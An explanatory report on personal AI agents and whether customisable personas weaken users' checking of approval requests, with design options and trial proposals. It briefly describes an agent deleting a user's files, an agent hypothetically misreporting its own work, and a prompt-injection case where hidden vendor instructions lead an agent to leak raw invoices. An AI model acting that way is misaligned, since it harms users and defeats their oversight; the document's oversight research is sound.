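Between September and December 2026, three AI companies released agents that act for individual users and rely on them to approve some actions. Meta launched Muse on September 8. OpenAI launched dots on September 29 and opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on December 2. Anthropic announced Duet on October 21. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026) describes it as a work agent for invited subscribers in the United States that keeps working across connected apps even when the user's devices are off.

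No published experiment appears to have varied a personal agent's persona and counted what its users then approved. Any claim about how a persona affects users' decisions is an inference from studies of robots, voices and chatbots.

### What users can change

Muse offers the widest choice of persona, with a name, an avatar, a communication style and custom voices. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) mentions none of these options and focuses on security, though it says that talking to Muse "works just like messaging another person".

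A dot appears as a colourful character that the user can name and customise. ChatGPT, the app that contains it, also has settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use, according to OpenAI's help centre. If those settings also affect a dot's messages, users can turn up the features that made people agree more often with a chatbot's wrong answers in Yazan and colleagues' browser experiment.

According to OpenAI, choosing a personality for ChatGPT changes only its style, not what it can do or the safety rules it follows. The personality also doesn't necessarily set the tone of everything ChatGPT writes. If a user with the "Friendly" setting asks for an email draft, the draft's tone follows her instructions and the context.

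OpenClaw, an open-source agent, takes its personality from a text file that the user can edit. A file like that can easily mix cosmetic and functional changes. "Be cheerful" affects the agent's manner, but "be bold and don't bother me with small questions" could also affect how often it stops to ask the user.

### Granting access

The woman with the wedding flight first has to decide what Ruby can access. Meta lets users choose which apps Muse connects to and how much it can do in each. Axios reports that a permission can be limited to a single task, service or transaction, or to a set period.

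Dots spread this decision over time. According to Voorhees, a new dot can access only its own virtual computer, and it asks for more access when a task requires it. To let a dot use their Mac, users click or tap the dot itself, so they give approval through the character they have customised.

If designing Ruby gave the woman a feeling of ownership, that feeling would be fresh when she connected her email and might lead her to let the agent send messages as well as read them. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has the heading "Dots are an extension of you", which is almost word for word the third step in the theory of how ownership leads to trust. However, the evidence for the later steps is weak. Participants in the Bristol study felt more ownership of a robot they had customized, but they didn't detectably trust it more. A new user may also be most cautious during set-up, because she hasn't yet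 seen the agent do anything.

A persona that affected this first decision could do as much harm as one that affected her later checks. Suppose that Ruby, if allowed to send email, would send 40 messages, two of them harmful, and that the woman would stop half of the harmful ones. If *g* is the chance that she grants the permission, the expected number of harmful messages that go out is:

*g* × 2 × (1 − 0.5)

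With *g* at 50%, that is 0.5. If a persona raised *g* to 60%, the number would rise to 0.6. It would also rise to 0.6 if the persona left *g* alone and reduced the share of harmful messages she stopped from 50% to 40%. A study that began after everyone had connected their email would miss the first effect entirely. (The permission also has benefits, of course, since the other 38 messages are the reason to grant it.)

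The consequences of granting access can be hard to foresee. According to Axios, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, wrote that an OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

Some requests ask the user for a single approval but give the agent ongoing access. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that a dot can log in to a website with a saved password once the user approves. It then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. If a shop keeps its customers signed in for a month, one approval gives the dot access to the account for that month, though a purchase may still need its own approval.

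### Approving single actions

Ruby does some things without asking the woman. Before anything leaves Muse's virtual computer, Sentinel checks for an existing policy that authorises the action. If it finds none, the user gets a notification asking her to approve the action, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta says Muse checks with the user before actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

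Users of dots can set Custom Rules, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Users also review and approve purchases made with ChatGPT Wallet, which stores their payment cards. Duet needs approval before taking certain sensitive actions.

A persona's influence on an approval depends partly on who appears to be asking. Meta's announcement describes both Sentinel asking for permission and Muse coming back to the user for approval. If the request for the $420 flight arrives in Ruby's chat thread and usual manner, the user makes the decision while dealing with the persona. If it arrives as a plain notice with the airline, date and price, there is no voice or friendly wording to influence her, and the studies of voices and warmth would hardly apply. Ownership might still have an effect, because it depends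 on how she feels about the agent rather than on what the screen shows.

A persona could affect her answer by making her read the details less closely, or by making her feel awkward about refusing even if she reads them just as closely. Her best protection against both is probably the material behind the request. The itinerary comes from the airline and the email from her cousin, so neither is written in Ruby's manner, but the message summarising them might be.

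The number of requests may matter more than their tone. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted workspace and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. A second AI agent reviewed them instead and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

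Reviewing all 720 at 20 seconds each would have taken a person four hours, or about 34 minutes for each action that the reviewing agent refused. Someone who approved everything without reading would have agreed with that agent 99% of the time. Staying attentive would be hard even with nothing else to do, and complacency is strongest when other tasks compete for attention. Errands should produce fewer requests than programming, but the user may soon get them from more than one agent. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that people will be able to control several dots.

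Frequent approval requests also tempt people to turn the requests off. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustrated users of Codex move to a "Full Access" mode, which has no such limits. This may be the decision at this stage that a persona can influence most. The woman can judge a flight by checking the date, but to decide whether she still wants to be asked, she has to judge Ruby as a whole. A likeable persona's most likely effect is a good general opinion of the agent.

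### Reviewing what the agent did

Muse keeps what Meta calls a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do, and Dots have a Recent Activity view. Unlike an approval request, a log doesn't interrupt the user, who has to decide to open it.

A sense of ownership could make the woman feel no need to inspect her agent's work, or it could make her enjoy seeing what the agent has been doing. Voorhees, who was plainly fond of his dot, looked at the log and published a screenshot with a caption about the dot's busy day. But he is only one user, a technology writer in his first week with the product, and he was reviewing it for his readers.

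The log itself probably contains little of the persona, but asking the agent what it did is easier than reading the log. Voorhees found that ChatGPT's search didn't work in his dot's thread, so he had to scroll back for anything from earlier in the day. Users with long threads may prefer to type "what did you book for me?" and read a reply in the persona's voice. They would then be relying on the agent's account of its own work when they are supposed to be checking it.

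Review also happens after the agent has acted, when only some mistakes can be reversed. Purchases that Muse makes through Link, a payment service from Stripe, can qualify for no-fee returns and cover for damaged or lost items. These protections would help if Ruby ordered the wrong toaster, but they are unlikely to help with a flight that has already left, and they can't retract a message telling the cousin to expect her on Saturday.

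### Why studies of advice apply only in part

Most of the experiments on personas and reliance gave people advice, which they could ignore at no cost. An agent's purchase or message takes effect. This changes what happens when a user is too agreeable, and also what happens when she isn't paying attention:

| | User agrees too readily | User pays no attention |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a question | She adopts a wrong answer | She keeps her own answer |
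| Request for approval | The wrong booking goes through | The booking waits |
| Action she has already authorised | No effect, because nobody asks her | The mistake takes effect unnoticed |

Experiments on advice mostly provide evidence about the first column and little about the bottom right cell, where a lapse of vigilance does the most damage. A persona that made users less attentive without making them more agreeable could look harmless in an advice study and still weaken their supervision of an agent with broad permissions.

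In many advice studies, participants also answered the question themselves before they saw the AI's answer, so they had something to compare it with. The woman delegated the flight search to avoid doing it herself. Unless she remembers the phone call with her cousin, she has no date in mind when the request arrives.

Other differences could make people more careful with an agent than they are in a laboratory. The user has her own money and her cousin's wedding at stake, while a participant who accepts a wrong trivia answer loses a few points at most. She will also discover some mistakes without checking, and a single early failure sharply reduced trust among the engineering students studied by Manzey and colleagues. Studies of advice could therefore overstate a persona's effect on large purchases and understate it for small, frequent actions that users don't read closely.

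### Why the user's check still matters

Whether a persona makes users careless matters because agents do make mistakes. An agent deleted Yue's files, and the AI reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe rejects about 1% of the Codex actions it examines. That figure is not an estimate of how often Ruby will get a booking wrong, because some rejected actions would have been harmless and programming is different from household errands.

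A false report of the agent's own work would be harder to catch than a wrong date. An agent might report that it had compared six airlines when it had looked at one. The flight it proposed could have the right date and a plausible price, so the approval screen would show nothing wrong. To discover the false report, the woman would have to open the log or search for fares herself.

Outsiders can also manipulate an agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI says its protections reduce this risk but don't remove it. When Muse launched, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that agents acting with little user input could damage reputations, leak medical information or "even deplete bank accounts", according to Fast Company Middle East.

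Users can't be expected to notice every such problem. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that an agent was misleading them.

### Whether the user should be the safeguard

People who favour relying on the user can point out that she pays for the flight and misses the wedding if the booking is wrong. She also knows things that no automated check does. Sentinel can confirm that Ruby has permission to spend $420, but it has no access to the phone call in which the cousin said "Friday". Even where the facts are clear, only she can say whether saving $80 is worth a 6 a.m. departure. She is also independent of Meta, which built both Muse and Sentinel. Without her approval, Meta's software would be checking other Meta software that spends her money.

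The opposing view is that this arrangement gives people a job they are known to do badly. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command of a kind that an automated check usually caught. An approval request that nobody reads adds delay but no protection. It may also harm the user, because a record of her approval makes the mistake look like her own decision. A company with such records has less reason to prevent the mistake.

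A user is well placed to catch a booking that doesn't fit her plans if the request shows the date and she has a moment to think about it. She is unlikely to catch a hidden instruction on a web page she never saw, or one harmful command among a hundred ordinary ones. Automated checks are better suited to catching those, although they also make errors.

A persona can undermine even the part of the job that suits her. She has an advantage over Sentinel because she can compare the booking with what she knows about her own life. If she approves it because the request comes from Ruby, she never makes that comparison, and the phone call with her cousin has no effect on her decision.

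## Choosing and testing persona options for people who supervise agents

A company that offers agents like Ruby, or an employer that gives them to its staff, can decide how much of the persona users see and when. It could leave the name, voice and look entirely to the user. It could also refuse personas of known people, ask for approval in a plain system voice, tell users when the model changes, offer an agent that disagrees, or keep personas out of high-stakes work. No published experiment appears to have tested any of these options on people supervising an agent with a persona, so each has to be judged on indirect evidence and its drawbacks.

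### What gets people to check

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to AI advisers that organisations offer to the public, such as an airline's chatbot. It separates skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance. All 18 studies it compares examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. So when a design reduces reliance, it is often unclear whether people checked more or just became more reluctant to accept any answer.

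General reminders that AI can be wrong had the weakest and most mixed effects. In a randomised trial with medical students, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they responded to its diagnostic advice. Links to sources, which make an answer easier to check, were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task.

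This suggests that the warning "Ruby can make mistakes" would help little. If the warning instead read "Ruby sometimes misses date changes in long email threads" and linked to the cousin's latest email, the woman would know what to check and could do it in seconds.

A general reminder did help in one experiment. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated numbers of objects in pictures, then saw AI advice, half of it good and half bad. Of three interventions, only a reminder to verify the advice significantly raised the rate at which people accepted good advice relative to bad, and only on the logic questions.

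The other two interventions highlighted uncertain words or left out the final answer. On the logic questions, both made people more likely to reject bad advice. They also seemed to reduce people's use of good advice, though that drop was not significant. Sessions took about ten minutes, and the paper warns that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

In the experiment, the AI's advice raised accuracy on the logic questions from 36% to 46%. Accuracy would have reached 62% if people had gone with the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it. They fell short partly by accepting bad advice and partly by rejecting good advice, so a design that only makes people more suspicious can't close the whole gap.

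### Free choice of name, voice and look

Some users need to choose the agent's voice. A person with hearing loss may understand a deep voice better than a high one, and a blind user who listens to every request may need a voice she can follow when it speaks quickly. Others will enjoy the agent more if they can choose its persona, which might determine whether they use an agent at all. People who customized a robot's personality, for example, felt more rapport with it.

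*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts relying too little as a failure, because people who avoid a good system lose its benefits. If the woman had found the agent too dull to set up, she would never have approved a wrong booking, but she might have booked the wrong flight herself from the same outdated invitation.

The evidence that customization causes harm is weak. In the Bristol study, customizing a robot greatly increased people's sense of ownership but did not detectably increase their trust, although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. For everyday errands, letting users freely choose cosmetic features is a reasonable default. It might slightly reduce how much they check the agent's work, but nobody has measured this.

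Companies should keep persona options separate from settings that change what the agent does. *"Good Enough" Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023) reports two studies of recommendation software, with 526 and 529 people, in which features that designers often use to increase trust, including control over the system, could lead to over-trust. That kind of control is closer to changing how the agent works than to picking its voice. But if both kinds of setting are on the same screen, a user who has only renamed the agent may feel that she has improved it.

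The order of set-up might matter as well. A company could ask the user what the agent may access before inviting them to design its character, so that any feeling of ownership from designing it comes too late to influence the permissions. This would take almost no extra work, but it is untested.

### Personas of known people

A familiar persona could lead users to trust an agent more than it has earned, but the evidence is limited. The Purdue study found more trust in a familiar persona, Kuch and colleagues detected no such effect, and neither team counted the errors users missed. Concerns about oversight alone would not justify banning familiar personas.

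Consent is a better reason for a rule. The woman's brother may not want an agent to argue with shops about refunds in his voice, and people who hear it may mistake the agent for him. A company can require his permission before it builds the voice, and let him withdraw that permission later.

The copy is fair to him because he gave permission, but that doesn't make his sister any more likely to read the itinerary. Labeling the voice as artificial may not help her much either, since in the voice-cloning experiments disclosure did not reduce trust. A company that allows such personas therefore still has to consider how the personas ask for approval.

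A complete ban on personas based on people the user knows would hurt some users. A man with memory problems might follow his daughter's voice more easily than a stranger's, and a consent rule would let him keep it. The case for refusing such a persona is stronger when the person is an expert in the agent's work, such as the user's accountant for a tax agent, because the user may credit the agent with that expertise.

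### Approval requests in a plain system voice

A company could let Ruby chat in any voice but send approval requests as plain notices, without her name, avatar or friendly phrasing. The main reason to do this is that people in the browser experiment by Yazan and colleagues agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm. No study has tested whether removing the persona at the moment of approval undoes this kind of effect.

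The evidence is better on what a request should contain. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

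Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. They saw one of four screens:

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
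| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen quoted the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. This statement was based on the system's records of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own account.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts may have helped further, but the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Each screen had only 20 participants, and Hossain and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

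People distinguished unsafe requests from legitimate ones better with the last screen than with the shortest one, and they needed less evidence to object. Calculated from the percentages, with rejecting an unsafe request counted as a hit, sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about 1.26 to 1.77 and the response criterion (*c*) fell from 0.75 to 0.19.

When unsafe requests are rare, that readiness to object mostly adds rejections of legitimate requests. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests are unsafe and people respond as they did in the study. People using the last screen would stop about three more unsafe requests than those using the shortest, but they would also reject about 58 more legitimate ones and take nearly five more hours. Detailed screens therefore make most sense for actions that could cause serious losses or are hard to reverse.

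A summary can also mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attackers to write harmless-looking summaries that exploit reviewers' automation bias. If the model that missed the cousin's email also writes the summary of the flight request, the summary will repeat the mistake.

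A good request for the wedding flight would therefore show where each important fact came from. It might read: "Lands Friday, 9:40 p.m. Wedding date taken from the invitation of March 3. This sender has written twice since then." The woman could open the later emails from the same screen. The request also shouldn't tell her what to do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on permission rules, used prompts that described each action without recommending approval.

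Better approval requests won't help people who have stopped reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the cases and uninformative requests to 31. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An agent that offers to stop asking after 20 quick approvals may therefore be mistaking the user's tiredness for a preference.

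The plain voice has modest drawbacks. A sudden change of tone may be jarring, and users who chose a voice because they can understand it need to keep it. For them, the notice could use the same voice but leave out the name, jokes and praise.

### Notices about a new model

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend telling users about changes to a model so that they know when to adjust their expectations. Blanchard and colleagues' findings suggest that a notice such as "Ruby has a new model" would be too general to change much. It might be more useful to tell users that the new model is better at comparing fares but more often misses a changed date in a long email thread.

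To tell users what an updated model does worse, the company must run the old and new models on the same tasks, compare their mistakes, and admit a weakness in a product it is promoting. If it sent a notice about every update, users would also learn to dismiss the notices, and some would recheck an agent that had improved. A sensible compromise is to send a notice only when an update makes some common kind of mistake more frequent.

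Some evidence supports the need for a notice. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, workers did worse when an update introduced new kinds of error, but it is unknown whether a notice would have helped them.

### An agent that disagrees

Some users already ask their AI for more pushback. For that pushback to help with oversight, the agent would have to question its own proposals as well as the user's plans. For instance, it could admit that it took a date from an old invitation.

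Even if the agent objected more often when it was wrong, most of its objections could be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 bookings are wrong, and the agent questions 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It would raise 204 objections, only six of them about wrong bookings. The woman would soon learn to ignore them, and the four wrong bookings the agent didn't question might look safer than before. If the agent questioned only 2% of the right bookings, about one objection in four would be justified, which might be enough to keep her reading them.

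A disagreeable persona has the weakest evidence of any option here, and an unfriendly manner isn't necessarily safer. A quiz experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025), which Blanchard and colleagues include, found that a polite AI made people less susceptible to its invented answers. A company could offer disagreement as a setting for people who want it, but should not count it as a safeguard until a trial shows that it helps people catch errors.

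### A plain interface for high-stakes work

An employer whose staff use an agent to pay suppliers could remove the avatar, the custom voice and the praise. Catching a slightly smaller share of errors matters more when each missed error costs thousands of dollars. The persona also has smaller benefits here, because staff will use the agent whether or not they find it charming.

However, people in the Georgia Tech experiments tended to follow robotic agents more than human-like ones, so removing the persona could make staff more likely to accept a wrong payment. The evidence doesn't show which effect would be larger. An employer that chooses a plain interface should treat it as a precaution and still measure the errors that staff miss.

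Staff also need enough time to check the agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goals while also judging whether the agent's steps are accurate, safe and wise. Removing an avatar doesn't reduce that workload, but having a second employee check large payments would. Software can also require more supervision for sensitive tasks. The *Singapore Consensus* describes how OpenAI's Operator agent uses a "watch mode" to require the user's active supervision on sites such as email, and declines some high-risk operations entirely.

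### A trial with planted errors

A company that offers persona choice could test whether the choice weakens oversight by randomly assigning new users either to choose a persona or to receive one. As in Tong's game, each assigned persona should be one that somebody in the other group chose. The agents would otherwise be identical.

Some weeks later, each user would receive one request with a planted error, such as a hotel booking for the wrong night, which they could discover by opening a linked email. The researchers would count how many people caught it. Asking users how carefully they had checked would not be enough, because *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that users often don't notice their own lapses in oversight. That finding comes from research that interviewed or observed 12 people about everyday AI use, then studied 36 programmers working with a coding agent.

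Someone might also reject the booking because she dislikes the hotel, so the app should ask everyone who rejects it what was wrong.

The number of users needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose 70% of people with an assigned persona catch the error, and the company wants to detect a fall to 60% among people who chose theirs. For 80% power at the 5% level, each group needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

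= 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353 people

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of users in each group who catch the error. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. If one user in five leaves before the planted request arrives, the company must recruit about 441 users per group.

Planting several errors per person would reduce these numbers, but noticing the first error could make people more alert to the later ones. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people who had seen the aid fail once were much less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis later.

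Users who have turned off approval requests will never see the planted one. The researchers should count them as having missed it, because a real error would have gone through. If they dropped these users from the analysis, a persona that led people to turn off approval requests could look harmless.

### Which results would justify restricting choice

Higher ratings of trust or liking would not justify restricting persona choice if people caught as many errors as before. A fall in the share of errors caught from 70% to 60% might, depending on what the errors cost. Suppose a user receives two wrong requests a year and loses $200 for each one she misses. The fall would cost her 0.1 × 2 × $200 = $40 a year on average, so a restriction would leave her worse off if choosing a persona is worth more than that to her. If each missed error cost $20,000, as might happen with payments to suppliers,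 the same fall would cost $4,000 a year, and few employers would pay that much to give users a more pleasant persona.

The company should also compare how many correct requests each group approved. If people who chose their persona approved more of those too, fewer needless rejections would offset part of the loss.

Before restricting choice, the company could run a second trial in which everyone keeps their chosen persona but half receive approval requests in a plain voice with links to the evidence. If that brought the share of errors caught back to 70%, users could keep their personas.

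Even if both groups of 353 caught 70% of the errors, a true fall of 5 percentage points would remain possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 7 points either way. The company would need about 1,320 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall that large when there is truly no difference.

### The ethics of planted errors

Planting an error means deceiving people about an agent they rely on. Researchers should ask for consent in advance by explaining that the agent may propose something wrong as a test. This warning may make both groups more careful and hide part of a persona's effect, but secretly sending false bookings to paying customers would be hard to defend.

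The error must also be harmless when people miss it. After the user approves the planted booking, the system should block it before it reaches the hotel or her card, and tell her immediately that it was a test, because she might otherwise phone her cousin about the new plans. A practice errand, such as a trip to an invented conference, would be safer, though people may check it less carefully than their own travel. Tests should not involve medical or urgent requests.

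People who catch the error may start rejecting correct proposals from a good agent, so they should be told that the researchers planted the error. In a workplace trial, the employer shouldn't see individual results, or staff could reasonably fear that they were the ones being tested. An independent ethics committee should review the plan before anyone takes part.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. It must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

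The article does not mention personas. A provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with a general reminder, but that kind of intervention had the weakest support in the review by Blanchard and colleagues. A persona is part of a system's design, and *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

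These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for a list of high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The delay is partly due to late technical standards for showing compliance. Only one of these standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

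Most personal agents may fall outside Article 14 even then. The high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, but not booking a flight or requesting a refund.

Whether Article 14 applies depends on the purpose for which the provider offers the system. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system can count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in its summary of the draft that asking a person to approve each action doesn't change the classification either. An agent that its provider markets for every kind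 of office work, including ranking job applicants, could therefore fall under Article 14, even if its users mostly ask it to book flights.
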